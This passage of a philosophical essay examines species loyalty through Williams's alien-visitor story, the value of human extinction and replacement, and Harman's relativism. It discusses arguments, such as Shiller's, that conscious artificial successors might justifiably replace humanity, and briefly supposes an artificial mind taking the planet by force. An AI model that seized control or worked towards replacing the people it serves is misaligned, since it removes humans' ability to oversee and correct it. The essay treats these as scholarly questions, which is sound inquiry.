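A ranking of outcomes can be the same for every agent even if there is no cosmic point of view, so giving up that point of view does not mean giving up neutral value. Hettinger's teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"*, point out that people who deny that humans are more important are also judging from a human point of view. We may have only the human point of view to judge from, but that doesn't settle which side we should favour.

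### The visitors

Williams tells the story in several versions. In the simplest, the visitors want to destroy us, which he considers an easy case because we try to defend ourselves. In another, they are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live very close to us. In a harder version, they are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking, and they run peaceful societies much more successfully than we do. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

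Humanity splits into collaborators and resisters. The resisters organise under the slogan "Defend humanity", which appeals to loyalty to one's species. Williams compares them to people defending an ethnic or cultural identity, such as the Basques. He says the main lesson of the story is that species loyalty is an ethical concept we already have, and that we use it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human.

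The collaborators appeal to moral principles they share with the visitors, and these principles might require humans to give up their prejudices. But suppose the visitors, who are fair-minded and know our history, decide that things will never get better in this part of the universe until they remove us. The collaborators might have to agree. If they were reluctant, Williams does not see how they could be sure their reluctance was not just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left to ask.

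Williams means the story to show that loyalty to one's species is a coherent and familiar ethical idea, and to warn that people who try to justify every human attachment from the outside may end up agreeing to their own removal. He does not claim that wise visitors would conclude that humans should be removed, or that loyalty outweighs everything else. He accepts that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty, and that people can reasonably argue about its merits.

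The story also does not show that the end of humanity would be bad only relative to humans, because readers can give the same answer to Williams's question for different reasons. One reader may side with humanity because she thinks its survival is the better outcome for everyone to aim at. Another may think its survival is better only relative to humans. A third may have no view about which outcome is better, but believe that people are entitled to fight for their own.

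### Is species like race?

Williams argued that favouring humans has a different structure from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they went beyond "he's black" and made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans don't seem to need any further claim. According to Grau, Savulescu replies that this difference is accidental. Racists could treat race as a sufficient reason, and people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, for instance that humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and had admitted that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. Grau reads Williams fairly, but on this reading the contrast does little to defend favouring humans, because racism would be no better if racists stopped giving reasons for it.

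Williams also draws a more important contrast between favouring humans over other animals and racism. Other animals cannot argue with us, so the only question is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about people of other races is already prejudiced. But the alien visitors can argue with us, and Williams says that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. So this difference between favouring humans and racism disappears in a conquest. Loyalty to one of two civilisations is much more like loyalty to a nation or an ethnic group than like preferring humans to cattle.

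Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines that half the human population turns out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks this would not bother us much, and concludes that species does not matter to us. Grau agrees about the reaction, but thinks it shows only that the biologist's concept of a species has no moral importance. The everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and would include both halves of the population. If Grau is right, though, the loyalty may not be to a species, and visitors who had lived among us for a thousand years might come to belong to the same "us". Like Grau, Patrone (2013) defends Williams against Savulescu, in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*.

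The two sides also disagree about what our practices show we value. Savulescu points out that we disconnect the feeding tubes of permanently unconscious patients, and infers that we value persons rather than humans as such. Grau doubts that removing a tube shows that we do not value the patient's life. He uses the philosopher Cora Diamond's counterexample that we don't eat our dead. A corpse is neither conscious nor rational, so those capacities cannot explain why we don't eat it.

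Diamond has also defended Williams's essay itself, and thinks critics including Singer and Jeff McMahan have misunderstood it. McMahan reads it as an argument against vegetarians, but Williams says that concern for animals is part of a humane outlook and that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. He rejects only the framework in which they condemn those policies.

Savulescu's remaining objection is to Williams's internalism about reasons. He says that on this view parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau calls this a caricature, since Williams allows people to reach new concerns by deliberating from their existing loyalties and values. More importantly, the dispute about internalism does not settle whether humans have a reason to be loyal to humanity. If some reasons do not depend on what anyone cares about,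 one of them could be a reason for that loyalty.

### How much partiality can a shared species justify?

McMahan wrote his doctorate under Williams and later published a memoir of him. In *Bernard Williams*, he argues that special relations strengthen our reasons to benefit and protect people, but not our reasons against harming them. A father has much more reason to save his own child than to save a stranger, but it would be absurd to think he has much less reason not to *kill* the stranger. McMahan adds that more significant relations can justify more partiality. He places sharing a species, like sharing a race, among the least significant relations and being someone's parent among the most significant.

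If McMahan is right about harming, even a strong loyalty to one's species would let each civilisation rescue its own people first but would not justify conquest. Some philosophers think he dismisses species too quickly. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, argues that species membership can plausibly affect whether killing someone is permissible. But McMahan, in *The ethics of killing*, suggests that partiality to our own species tends to make us less sensitive to the lives of outsiders, and compares this to nationalism.

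Savulescu himself has helped to develop a weak version of partiality. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) return to the burning building, with a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person in another. They think a rescuer who can save only one must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is a person too, they find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. They suggest this is because humans share only with one another the history in which their distinctive capacities developed.

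Pugh and colleagues are cautious about this proposal. A man may save his drowning brother instead of two strangers, but he may not save one stranger instead of two because the one shares his race. Their account therefore works only if shared history is valuable in a way that shared race is not, and they admit that if it fails, favouring humans may be no better than racism. Even if it succeeds, it gives us only weak reasons to favour humans, which apply after we have met our stronger duties to persons of every species.

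Partiality this weak would not even support self-defence if A and B had to act on their rankings of outcomes. If A gives its own welfare 1.1 times the weight of B's and B attacks, the outcome scores 14 on A's ranking if A lets itself be destroyed and only 6.3 if it fights back. Fighting becomes the better choice only at a weight of about 3.7. Few people would tell A to accept extinction on these grounds, but hardly anyone who thinks A may fight has first decided on a weight that high. Their belief probably has a different source, such as a right not to be attacked.

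### If humans may, may the visitors?

If humans may side with humans, it is hard to deny that the alien visitors may side with their own kind. Williams says that we have no need to spell out species loyalty on Earth because no other creature here could be moved by loyalty to its own species, but the visitors could be. Anyone who insists that only humans may favour their own would have to claim that humanity has absolute importance, which Williams rejects.

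If both sides may favour their own, each has an agent-relative reason to do so. Such reasons fit well with agent-relative value but do not require it. Like the parents Regan describes, the members of each civilisation could feel entitled to favour their own without thinking that their own good is the greater good.

"Siding with" one's own may mean only rescuing and defending them, which two civilisations can both do without going to war. If it also includes conquest, neither the visitors who destroy humanity nor the humans who fight back do anything wrong. Williams quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who said that he and a tiger attacking him would both be in the right: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." People who accept this can still fight the visitors, but they have no grounds to accuse them of wrongdoing. In Philosophy Now's *The Allegory of the Alien Invasion*,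 aliens farm and slaughter humans, and the narrator guesses that they justify this by pointing to how humans treated "lesser species". If the narrator accepted a rule permitting conquest on behalf of one's own kind, he or she would have no reply.

Singer thinks that neither humans nor aliens may favour their own kind just because it is their own. As Grau quotes him, the right answer to Williams's question is "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer finds it fanciful that a fair and far-sighted judge could ever see no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome our species instinct and accept it. A neutral ranking of outcomes requires this if everyone must act on it. It also forbids the aliens to conquer Earth just because their own people would benefit.

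Savulescu appeals to self-interest to allow for resistance. He says that morality may require people to give up their lives, yet they may have most reason to desert their duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone who believes in universal principles could *morally* justify resisting. A better answer for such a person is that humans could resist because the attack is unjust, which would also give a third civilisation with no ties to either side a reason to help them.

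This leads to the answer that only the victims may fight for their own. That is the most natural verdict on an unprovoked invasion, and McMahan's distinction between protecting and harming helps to explain it. But it does not especially support agent-relative value, because the third civilisation could apply the rule without knowing which side was human, and if humans were the invaders, they would no longer be permitted to fight for their own. The rule also does not help when there is no aggressor, for example when two peaceful species both need the last habitable planet. We then still have to ask whether each may favour its own.

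### Changing the case

Thought experiments can show that a set of attitudes is coherent and can separate considerations that usually occur together, but they cannot show that a reaction is correct. Reactions to alien invasions are especially likely to be distorted because readers are among the intended victims, and may reach a verdict out of fear before they think about value. Films add to the problem because, as Williams observes, they usually make hostile aliens slimy or metallic and friendly ones furry or cute, which steers the audience's judgment. Changing one feature of the story at a time helps show what people are reacting to.

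If the attackers in the violent version were human rather than alien, their victims would still be permitted to defend themselves. Species loyalty is therefore not needed to explain why humans may resist violent aliens, and we learn little about relative value from this "easy" version of the story.

A painless takeover involves no deaths or suffering, but many people would still object to alien visitors who rewrote human culture. Grau criticises Savulescu for treating this case as if the visitors would remove only the prejudice in favour of humans, when Williams's visitors would remove anything that made us too independent. Suppose now that humans could vote freely on whether to accept the change. If people would no longer object, their objection was to coercion, which an agent-neutral ranking can also count as bad. If they would still mourn a way of life that its members gave up willingly,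 they may be attached to it because it is theirs, or they may think that anyone should regret its loss.

The hardest case is one in which the visitors are morally better than us. Grau reports that Savulescu accepts that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. Grau takes this as a reason to doubt the theory, while Singer is willing to accept what his own principles imply. Grau doubts that argument will ever fully settle such disagreements, but changing the case could at least show what this one is about. Suppose that the visitors plan to remove some *other* flawed species on a distant planet, and humans are only watching. People who still object are probably not moved by loyalty to humanity, since humanity is in no danger. They may think it is wrong to kill any whole people for the sake of improvement. People who object only when the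 victims are human are more likely to be showing species loyalty, although fear could also explain the difference.

The visitors might instead be no better than us but able to produce more welfare. Suppose humans and visitors would each get 8 units of welfare from peace, and the visitors would get 20 if they took over the Earth and wiped us out. Adding up welfare favours the takeover (20 versus 16). But a neutral evaluator who subtracts 9 for the destruction of a civilisation gives the takeover 11 and prefers peace. So someone who is horrified by the takeover has reason to reject simple addition, but doesn't yet have reason to reject neutral value.

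In all these variations somebody acts, and people may be judging the act when they mean to judge the outcome. A cleaner case would remove the visitors' choice. Suppose that an asteroid will destroy either Earth or the visitors' planet, and nobody can affect which. A human traveller on a distant ship will live equally well in either case. She would probably hope that it misses Earth, and she could understand a visitor who hoped the opposite. We should expect these hopes if value is relative, as with Cullity's two parents. A defender of neutral value can still say that her hope, like the widow's grief, expresses attachment and is not a judgement that the loss of Earth would be worse. But we could also gradually increase the population of the visitors' planet, until ten or a thousand times as many would die there as on Earth. If at some point she became ashamed of her hope, we would have a rough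 measure of how much partiality she was willing to defend.

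## Arguments about extinction and replacement

The deaths in a conquest are enough to make it terrible, so to test whether the end of a civilisation is a further loss, philosophers often imagine an ending in which nobody dies early. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, supposes that people stop having children and the last generation lives out its natural lifespan, until humanity dies out in about 2200. Some would call this a loss from any point of view, while others would call it a loss only for people who had hoped for descendants.

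### Lenman and the last generation

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argued that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter when humanity disappears. He starts from the fact that extinction can be delayed but not avoided. Handfield explains in *A good exit* that the stars will eventually go out and leave too little energy for living things. Some generation therefore has to be the last. Its members will see their projects end with them, and Lenman compares their dismay to that of people who had planned to have children and find that they can't. But if humanity lasts another thousand years, a different generation will suffer the same misfortune, so he writes that, seen from outside, the date makes "no very obvious difference".

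From within a generation, however, people want successors who will think about them and their work. Lenman regards this wish as reasonable and thinks it can be part of a good life, but it would not justify having children who were sure to suffer badly.

Lenman also denies that a species can die young. A person who dies at twenty misses the later stages of a normal human life. Whether today belongs to humanity's childhood or its old age, however, depends on how long humanity lasts. Unless history has a goal, humanity has no proper lifespan to fall short of.

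Lenman's argument works for the misfortune of coming last, but a later ending also means more lives. Suppose each generation of A enjoys 8 units of welfare, except that the last one loses 2 because its projects come to nothing. If A ends after one more generation, the total is 6. If it ends after ten, the total is 78. The loss of 2 occurs in both histories, as Lenman says it must. The difference of 72 is the welfare of nine additional generations, and to dismiss it he needs a separate premise, that creating happy people does not make the world better. Many philosophers accept that premise, but it doesn't follow from the fact that someone has to be last.

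Handfield finds a further asymmetry. In every possible history, the last generation would have been better off if humanity had continued. No last generation can complain that humanity went on too long, because it would never have existed if humanity had ended sooner. Reasons based on benefits to particular people therefore always favour going on. The philosopher Cholbi challenges Lenman more directly, arguing that people who take an impersonal view of the future and care only about consequences have at least as much reason as people with personal attachments to hope that humanity outlives them.

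To test whether a long history is good in itself, Handfield compares two imaginary populations. One is about the size of New York and dies out fairly soon, while the other is about the size of Swindon and lasts far longer. Each contains the same number of people over its whole history, and each life in one is as good as a matching life in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either. If he is right, Lenman is correct about length as such, and the date of extinction matters impersonally only because of what the extra time would contain.

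### What an impartial observer could regret

The simplest answer is that the extra time would contain good lives. Total utilitarianism measures the value of a population by adding up its members' welfare, so on this view the loss of a long future in which people flourish is enormous. It also implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

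In an abstract on the Queen's University website, Owen Clifton raises two objections to the utilitarian account of extinction. The first is that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. The second is that losing a utopia seems terrible and losing a dystopia does not, even though a dystopia might contain more happiness overall, for example if it had a much larger population. Clifton's paper (2025) considers whether the value of rational activity better explains why extinction is bad. That value would also be agent-neutral, unless the reasoning of one's own people counted for more than anyone else's.

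Other neutral theories are less favourable to survival. Handfield sorts population theories by whether they treat an additional life as normally good, normally bad or neither. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, may rank an empty world as best, so an agent-neutral theory can imply that extinction is good.

Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), gives a reason for regret that does not depend on adding up lives. He holds that humanity has *final value*, which means it is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a natural wonder. Its value lies in capacities such as complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons and the ability to make art and science. The right response to something with final value includes wanting it to last. This fits the common attitude that humanity should continue indefinitely but need not be as numerous as possible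 at any one time. Frick therefore has a reason, which Handfield does not recognise, to prefer the small, long-lived population. Handfield concedes that it is very hard to argue about what is valuable in itself without begging the question.

Frick compares humanity to things we can cherish without wanting more of them. Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that this works for the Great Sphinx, which, unlike individual humans, does not need replacing every eighty years. If we cherish humans as individuals, we can cherish them all and still let the species die out, a conclusion Frick has told her he does not intend. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest, because wanting a forest to last commits us to planting new trees in it but not to planting a second forest.

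In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) raises two doubts about Frick's approach, one of which is whether humanity deserves to be cherished. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Humans have also driven other species extinct at a rate comparable to the great mass extinctions, so anyone who wants to preserve valuable things has a particular reason to object to us.

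The other doubt concerns people who turn to final value because they don't think extra happy lives make the world better. They usually say that adding such a life leaves the world neither better nor worse. But this kind of neutrality tends to cancel out other goods. If a future contains something of great value along with billions of additional people, adding those people can stop that future from being better than extinction. Final value then counts in favour of survival but doesn't establish that survival is better all things considered.

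Achievements are a third candidate. Parfit described people who value the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world more than the sum of happiness, and who would regret extinction mainly because the greatest achievements are still to come. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's related idea that humanity would leave important work undone if it died out soon. It contrasts this idea with the complaint that extinction would waste an opportunity to produce welfare.

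Mogensen shows that a concern for excellence need not favour a long future. Francis Ford Coppola might have had a greater career if he had stopped making films after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979. If we judge a species by its average level of achievement, as we might judge an artist, its later centuries could lower that average even if they contained much good work. Thomas Hurka has suggested that an achievement is worth most the first time, so that proving the same theorem again eventually adds nothing. A long-lived civilisation will at some point run short of new achievements unless the supply is very large.

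### Attachments and debts

Samuel Scheffler's account seems more personal. He imagines a doomsday soon after our natural deaths, and thinks that if we knew about it, many of the things we do now would stop seeming worthwhile. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* includes his conclusion that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. Without humanity's survival, we would find it harder to treat anything else as mattering.

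This claim is about what is good *for* people now alive, so it can be entirely agent-neutral. If the end of humanity would make the lives of the last few generations less meaningful, an outsider can count that as bad, just as an outsider can count their headaches as bad. In a note, Handfield says he calls such reasons partial for convenience and because they have extra force for the people whose projects are at stake, but he grants that any minimally benevolent observer would also want those projects to flourish.

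Fanciullo reports that Scheffler's later work separates two kinds of reason for caring about future generations. Some depend on our attachments, and these are agent-relative if they refer to the attachment. The others come from the value of humanity itself and apply to everyone.

According to Mogensen, G. A. Cohen drew a similar distinction in his defence of conserving valuable things. *Personal valuing* means caring about something because of its relation to oneself, while *particular valuing* means caring about a particular thing for its own sake and refusing to swap it for something better. A couple in A may love the local cathedral because they married there. A traveller from B who has no such connection may also love it and object to replacing it with a finer one. Only the couple's reason is agent-relative. People who think of conquest in terms of welfare can easily miss the traveller's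 reason, because it is impartial but does not treat the cathedral as replaceable.

Lenman's wish for successors is relative when it is a wish for successors to one's own generation. Handfield uses a simple model to show how such a wish can conflict with impartial value. He divides the wellbeing of generation *i* into private goods, *p*, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, *s*, which it gains when later generations carry on its projects:

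*wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)*

Here *n* is the number of generations there will ever be. Suppose the people of A gain 2 units if another generation follows them, but that generation would have a wellbeing of −5, so it would be better for it not to exist. Having children would benefit the parents but lower total wellbeing by 3. Parents who thought they should have children anyway would be giving their own generation extra weight.

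Handfield thinks conflicts of this kind are almost certain if humanity survives long enough. In about five billion years the sun will swell and engulf the Earth, and even if people move elsewhere, usable energy will eventually run short. The last generations will then have strong reasons of their own to go on, even though they will have impartial reasons to stop. Handfield uses this to argue that extinction need not be a catastrophe, but the argument has little bearing on the near future. He accepts that even after a nuclear war later generations would have some chance of flourishing, which would have to be weighed.

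Another way to tie the loss to particular people is to ask whom extinction would *wrong*. Finneron-Burns approaches extinction through contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. People who never exist cannot reject anything, so if everyone alive freely agreed to have no more children, it is hard to say who would have a complaint. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, answer that our forebears would, because many of them sacrificed life and limb for posterity and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

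Kaczmarek and Beard's duty to keep past sacrifices worthwhile may be only partly agent-relative. If invaders wiped out humanity, they would make our ancestors' sacrifices less worthwhile, and an impartial observer could regret that. The heirs may also owe a debt of gratitude that the invaders don't, and that debt would be agent-relative. The duty could also favour conquest. If B's ancestors died for the dream of ruling A's land, B would make their sacrifices worthwhile by conquering A. Kaczmarek and Beard therefore need to restrict the duty to sacrifices for a morally acceptable cause, which means that it no longer rests only on the wishes of the dead.

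The accounts differ in who has reason to regret an extinction, and also in whether another civilisation could make up for it.

| What extinction takes away | Who has reason to regret it | Could another civilisation make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Future welfare | Everyone | Yes, by producing as much |
| The final value of humanity (Frick) | Everyone | No, since this particular thing is gone |
| Future achievements | Everyone | Yes, if it achieves the same things |
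| Meaning in the lives of the last generations (Scheffler) | Everyone, with extra force for them | Only if it carries on their projects |
| Successors of one's own (Lenman) | Those whose successors they would be | Only if they can see it as their successor |
| The point of past sacrifices (Kaczmarek and Beard) | Everyone, and perhaps the heirs most of all | Only if it is the kind of future the dead had in mind |

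### How much could humanity's own value weigh?

Fanciullo thinks that, as far as impartial reasons go, we should drop everything in this table except future welfare. He asks us to picture a future in which every life is barely worth living, and then to make the lives slightly worse, one at a time, until every life is barely *not* worth living. He assumes that most people would prefer the first future to extinction, and extinction to the last. If only welfare counts, survival stops being better than extinction when total welfare reaches zero. If humanity also has value of its own, survival should still be better when the total is slightly below zero, because that value can make up for some misery.

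But if humanity's great value cannot make up for any net misery, so that the verdict changes as soon as total wellbeing turns negative, then that value only breaks ties, and a slight difference in how well one person's life goes would outweigh it. If it can make up for some net misery, there must be a first future too miserable for it to redeem, and Fanciullo can see no principled way of saying which future that is.

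Defenders of final value might reply that some of these futures can't be ranked precisely against extinction. It seems wrong to call either Einstein or Bach the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. Extinction and a slightly miserable future might also lack a precise ranking. Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent, but thinks it only moves the difficulty, because the series must still contain a first future that is definitely worse than extinction.

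The argument is less damaging than it looks, because the same complaint applies to anyone who values more than one thing. People who value both welfare and fairness cannot say exactly how much welfare they would give up for a fair division, but few of them conclude that fairness is worth nothing. Similarly, the neutral evaluator who subtracted 9 units for any conquest could not say why the figure should be 9 rather than 10. Fanciullo's view avoids the problem because it includes only one value, but that doesn't show that there is only one. His argument also doesn't apply to reasons that depend on attachments, which he sets aside.

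Even so, if he is right, an impartial observer has reason to regret only the future welfare lost in an extinction, and another civilisation might supply that welfare instead.

### When someone else fills the space

In the example, the total is 16 under peace and 14 if B conquers A. A loses all 8 of its units, but B gains 6 by taking over A's resources, so the neutral total falls by only 2. If a plague had instead killed everyone in A and made its land unusable, B would have stayed at 8 and the total would have fallen by 8. B's expansion therefore offsets three quarters of the loss of A. If A conquers B, A gains only 4 units, which offsets half the loss of B.

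The same reasoning can be applied to humanity. Let *L* be the value of the future we would otherwise have. Let *q* be the chance that another civilisation would use the same resources if we died out, and let *f* be the value it would produce with them, as a fraction of *L*. The expected loss from our extinction is then

*L*(1 − *qf*).

If no other civilisation could reach this part of the universe, *q* is zero and all of *L* is at stake. If there is an even chance that one would arrive, and it would do as well as we would, half of *L* is at stake. In this sense, human extinction might matter less if others would replace us. For the conquest of A, *L* is 8, *q* is 1 and *f* is three quarters, which gives the loss of 2.

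The formula's result depends heavily on *f*, which measures value, and a civilisation can fill a great deal of space without producing much value. If the newcomers had no conscious experiences and made nothing of worth, *f* would be zero and they would replace none of the value lost. If they filled the space with suffering, *f* would be negative, and our extinction would be worse than if the space had stayed empty. People who find comfort in the idea that other civilisations could replace ours are therefore assuming that those civilisations would have reasonably good values, or would at least do good by accident. Which values tend to spread furthest is a separate question about competition.

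Mogensen describes a view on which we should be wary of that assumption. Our present values are no doubt mistaken in many ways, but improving them might give us the best chance of a good future. The alternatives are to leave the future to indifferent nature or to the values of some successor species, and we have little reason to be confident in either. This would be a neutral reason to care about our own survival, because it is based on the future being more likely to go well if it is ours, not on its mattering more. The argument depends on evidence, and B could make the same argument about itself. If we knew only that another civilisation had survived long enough to reach the stars, we would have little basis for ranking its values below our own.

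Someone who cares about particular things sees replacement differently. After every mass extinction, the diversity of life has eventually risen again. Mogensen mentions that the asteroid impact that caused the most recent one also gave rise to today's tropical rainforests. This might console someone who wants there to be many species, but not someone who cherishes the species that died. In the same way, B may make up for A's lost welfare without replacing A. If A and B each have final value, a conquest leaves one such civilisation where there were two, however large the survivor becomes.

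If achievement matters most, the loss depends on how much the two civilisations duplicate each other's work. Suppose that A and B are working separately towards the same theorems. On Hurka's principle, the second proof adds little or nothing, so if A is destroyed, the only discoveries lost are those that B would never make. A civilisation with unusual music or an unusual way of doing mathematics would be a greater loss to everyone than one that resembled its neighbours.

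For the people of A, it matters more whether B continues what they began. Handfield says that if an unrelated alien species produced the cultural achievements we hope for from our descendants, this would contribute nothing to our wellbeing. He thinks cultural continuity is needed but shared biology is not, and he suggests that the benefit could vary with how closely the later generations are related to the earlier ones. The last people of A could take some consolation if B learned their language and finished their work, even though B destroyed them, but they would have nothing to look forward to if B burned their libraries.

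### Would worthy successors be enough?

On some definitions, humanity could survive the extinction of our species, because the word also covers successors that humans might create. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not belong to our species. Toby Ord, who writes about risks to humanity's survival, wants the word to include any new moral agents to whom we give rise.

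Finneron-Burns uses several cases to show why such definitions are attractive. In one, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can survive but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, leaving them without complex language, science or art. The species survives in both cases, yet most people who worry about extinction would find these outcomes as troubling as extinction itself. They seem to want to preserve intelligence and culture, along with lives that go well.

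But machines might have all of these. Finneron-Burns considers *uploads* (minds transferred from brains to computers) and conscious artificial intelligences, which might make discoveries, feel emotions and live much longer than we do. Anyone who values only the capacities and the flourishing has no reason to mind if such machines replace us. Bostrom says that it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants ceased to belong to our species, and that the change might be very desirable, depending on what they became. Derek Shiller goes further in *In defence of artificial replacement* (2017), arguing that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than humans, we should bring about our own extinction so that they can have the resources.

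Shiller's argument needs stronger premises than Bostrom's remark, because it would oblige us to make a change rather than accept one. The successors must be conscious, or there will be no lives to go better. They must also do more good with our resources than we and they could do together. If A stands for humanity and B for its successors, B would have to reach more than 16 on its own, and it reaches only 14. Mogensen warns that it is very hard to reason in advance about what such minds would be like, since they might differ from ours more than any animal's does. Wrongly judging them conscious would be a serious mistake, because after our extinction there might be nobody left to regret it.

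Finneron-Burns rejects replacing humans with machines, even machines that can do everything humans can. Like Bernard Williams, she appeals to what matters to us. We feel kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us that humans, not robots, do these things. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, human extinction is no better if intelligent life continues without us.

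That last claim is stronger than her argument for it. Because human beings matter specially to us, we may prefer a future with humans to one without them. But it doesn't follow that we should be indifferent between flourishing successors and an empty planet. A mathematician who hopes that her grandchildren will prove a famous conjecture may still be glad to think that someone else will. Someone can therefore accept Finneron-Burns's definition, agree that humanity would have ended, and still rank the successors well above an empty planet. Their disagreement with Shiller would then be about whether successors should replace us while we still exist and can object.

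Kinship is also less tied to biology than her definition implies. Mogensen describes a future with no human organisms but billions of computer-based minds, which descend from scans of human brains and have psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many people would think this very different from extinction as they usually imagine it. Frick describes the converse case, in which each human generation starts from scratch and does not know that earlier ones existed. These humans could not remember their grandparents, as the uploads might. Much of what we mean by humanity has gone, even though the species continues.

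Mogensen offers two ways of deciding who would count as continuing humanity. If we want to conserve what already exists, we should look for minds and bodies like ours, so an artificial mind with nothing human about it could never count. If we care about the quality of the values that govern the future, likeness matters less than how the change came about. Our descendants could become very strange and still count, as long as we could endorse each step. An artificial mind could also count on this view, but not if it had taken the planet by force.

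The welfare figures do not measure that difference. If A's people chose to have no more children and left their land to B, A would end at 0 and B might still reach 14, just as after a conquest. Anyone who thinks the bequest would be a better outcome than the conquest has to count coercion as bad in itself, and Parfit allows that a neutral theory can do this.

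## The argument for relativism: indifferent invaders

Gilbert Harman imagined beings from space who do not care at all about human life or happiness, unlike the alien visitors in Bernard Williams's story, who shared some moral principles with their human collaborators. The fact that an action would injure one of us gives Harman's beings no reason to avoid it. Harman thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to harm us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and think of them as terrible enemies to drive off or even destroy, but he regarded that as a different kind of judgement.

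The story comes from his paper "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), also published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). His argument has five steps:

1. Saying that an agent ought not to do something implies that the agent has a reason not to do it.
2. An agent's reasons all stem from the agent's own goals, desires or intentions.
3. The invaders have no goal, desire or intention that sparing humans would serve.
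4. So the invaders have no reason to spare humans.
5. So it is a mistake to say that they ought not to harm us.

Step 2 is a form of internalism about reasons. Harman assumed it and postponed a full defence. He also assumed that Kant's followers are wrong to think reason alone can motivate. Step 3 is part of the story, and it must be read strictly, because invaders who wanted to trade with us would have some reason to keep us alive.

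### What an agent ought to do and what ought to happen

Harman's argument is about what he calls *inner judgements*, which are judgements that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it is right or wrong of them to do it. Anyone who makes an inner judgement assumes that the relevant moral considerations could motivate the agent. We make no such assumption when we call someone evil or an enemy, or call an institution unjust.

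Harman's example on Earth is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting "the family" and despising everyone else. His employers send him to kill a bank manager called Bernard J. Ortcutt. Moral arguments would only amuse the employee. Harman thinks we would misuse language if we said that the employee ought not to kill Ortcutt, though we can call him a criminal and set the police on him.

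The sentence "they ought not to go around killing people" can express an expectation that they won't, a belief that killing is not in their interest, a judgement that the killings are a bad thing, or a judgement that the killers are acting wrongly. Harman's argument applies only to the last of these. He accepts that it is terrible that Murder, Incorporated kills people. He even allows us to call the killing of Ortcutt a wrong action, as long as we are evaluating what happened and not saying that it was wrong *of the killer*.

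Even if the argument is sound, it leaves open whether the destruction of humanity would be bad. A hurricane has no reason to spare anyone, but the deaths it causes are still terrible. Likewise, B's conquest of A lowers total welfare whether or not B had any reason to hold back. Harman says he is neither asserting nor denying that some moralities are objectively better than others. Someone could accept all five steps and still believe that the end of a civilisation is bad from every point of view. A third civilisation that cared about the victims would then have a reason to step in.

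Harman applies the same distinction to slavery. He imagines a slave-owning society in which nothing in the shared morality counts against slavery. We can say that this society is unjust and that slavery ought not to exist there, but he thinks we cannot properly say that it is wrong of the owners to keep slaves.

### Does "ought" imply a reason?

Harman's evidence for the link between "ought" and reasons is mostly how sentences sound. To him, "Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. He finds it less odd to say the same of Stalin, so he doesn't think the enormity of the crime explains the oddness. We can at least imagine a Stalin who dreaded the millions of deaths he foresaw and went ahead in anguish because he thought the alternative was worse. Moral considerations could have moved that Stalin, but Harman supposes they could not have moved Hitler.

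But a statement can be too weak and still be true. A speaker who says only that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination seems to have nothing stronger to say, which may be why the remark sounds odd. And if it was not wrong of Hitler to order the extermination, it is hard to see how ordering it could show that he was evil.

Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, distinguishes senseless remarks from pointless ones. If a driver runs over a pedestrian, a passenger can sensibly tell him that he ought not to have done it, but it would be senseless to say this to the car. Lomasky thinks it would be equally senseless to say it to a man with brain damage who has frightened a child by stroking its hair, if he cannot understand or respond to such criticism. The gangster, by contrast, will understand and probably agree if someone tells him that killing Ortcutt is his job and he ought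 to get it over with. If it makes sense to tell him that he ought to kill Ortcutt, it should also make sense to tell him that he ought not to, even though it is pointless because he won't listen.

Lomasky supports this by changing the audience. Suppose we are talking to someone who is horrified by murder but believes that people must keep their promises, and knows that the gangster has promised to kill Ortcutt. Telling this person "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" could settle a real question. Similarly, humans deciding whether to collaborate with Harman's invaders could sensibly discuss whether the invaders were acting wrongly, even if the invaders would never listen.

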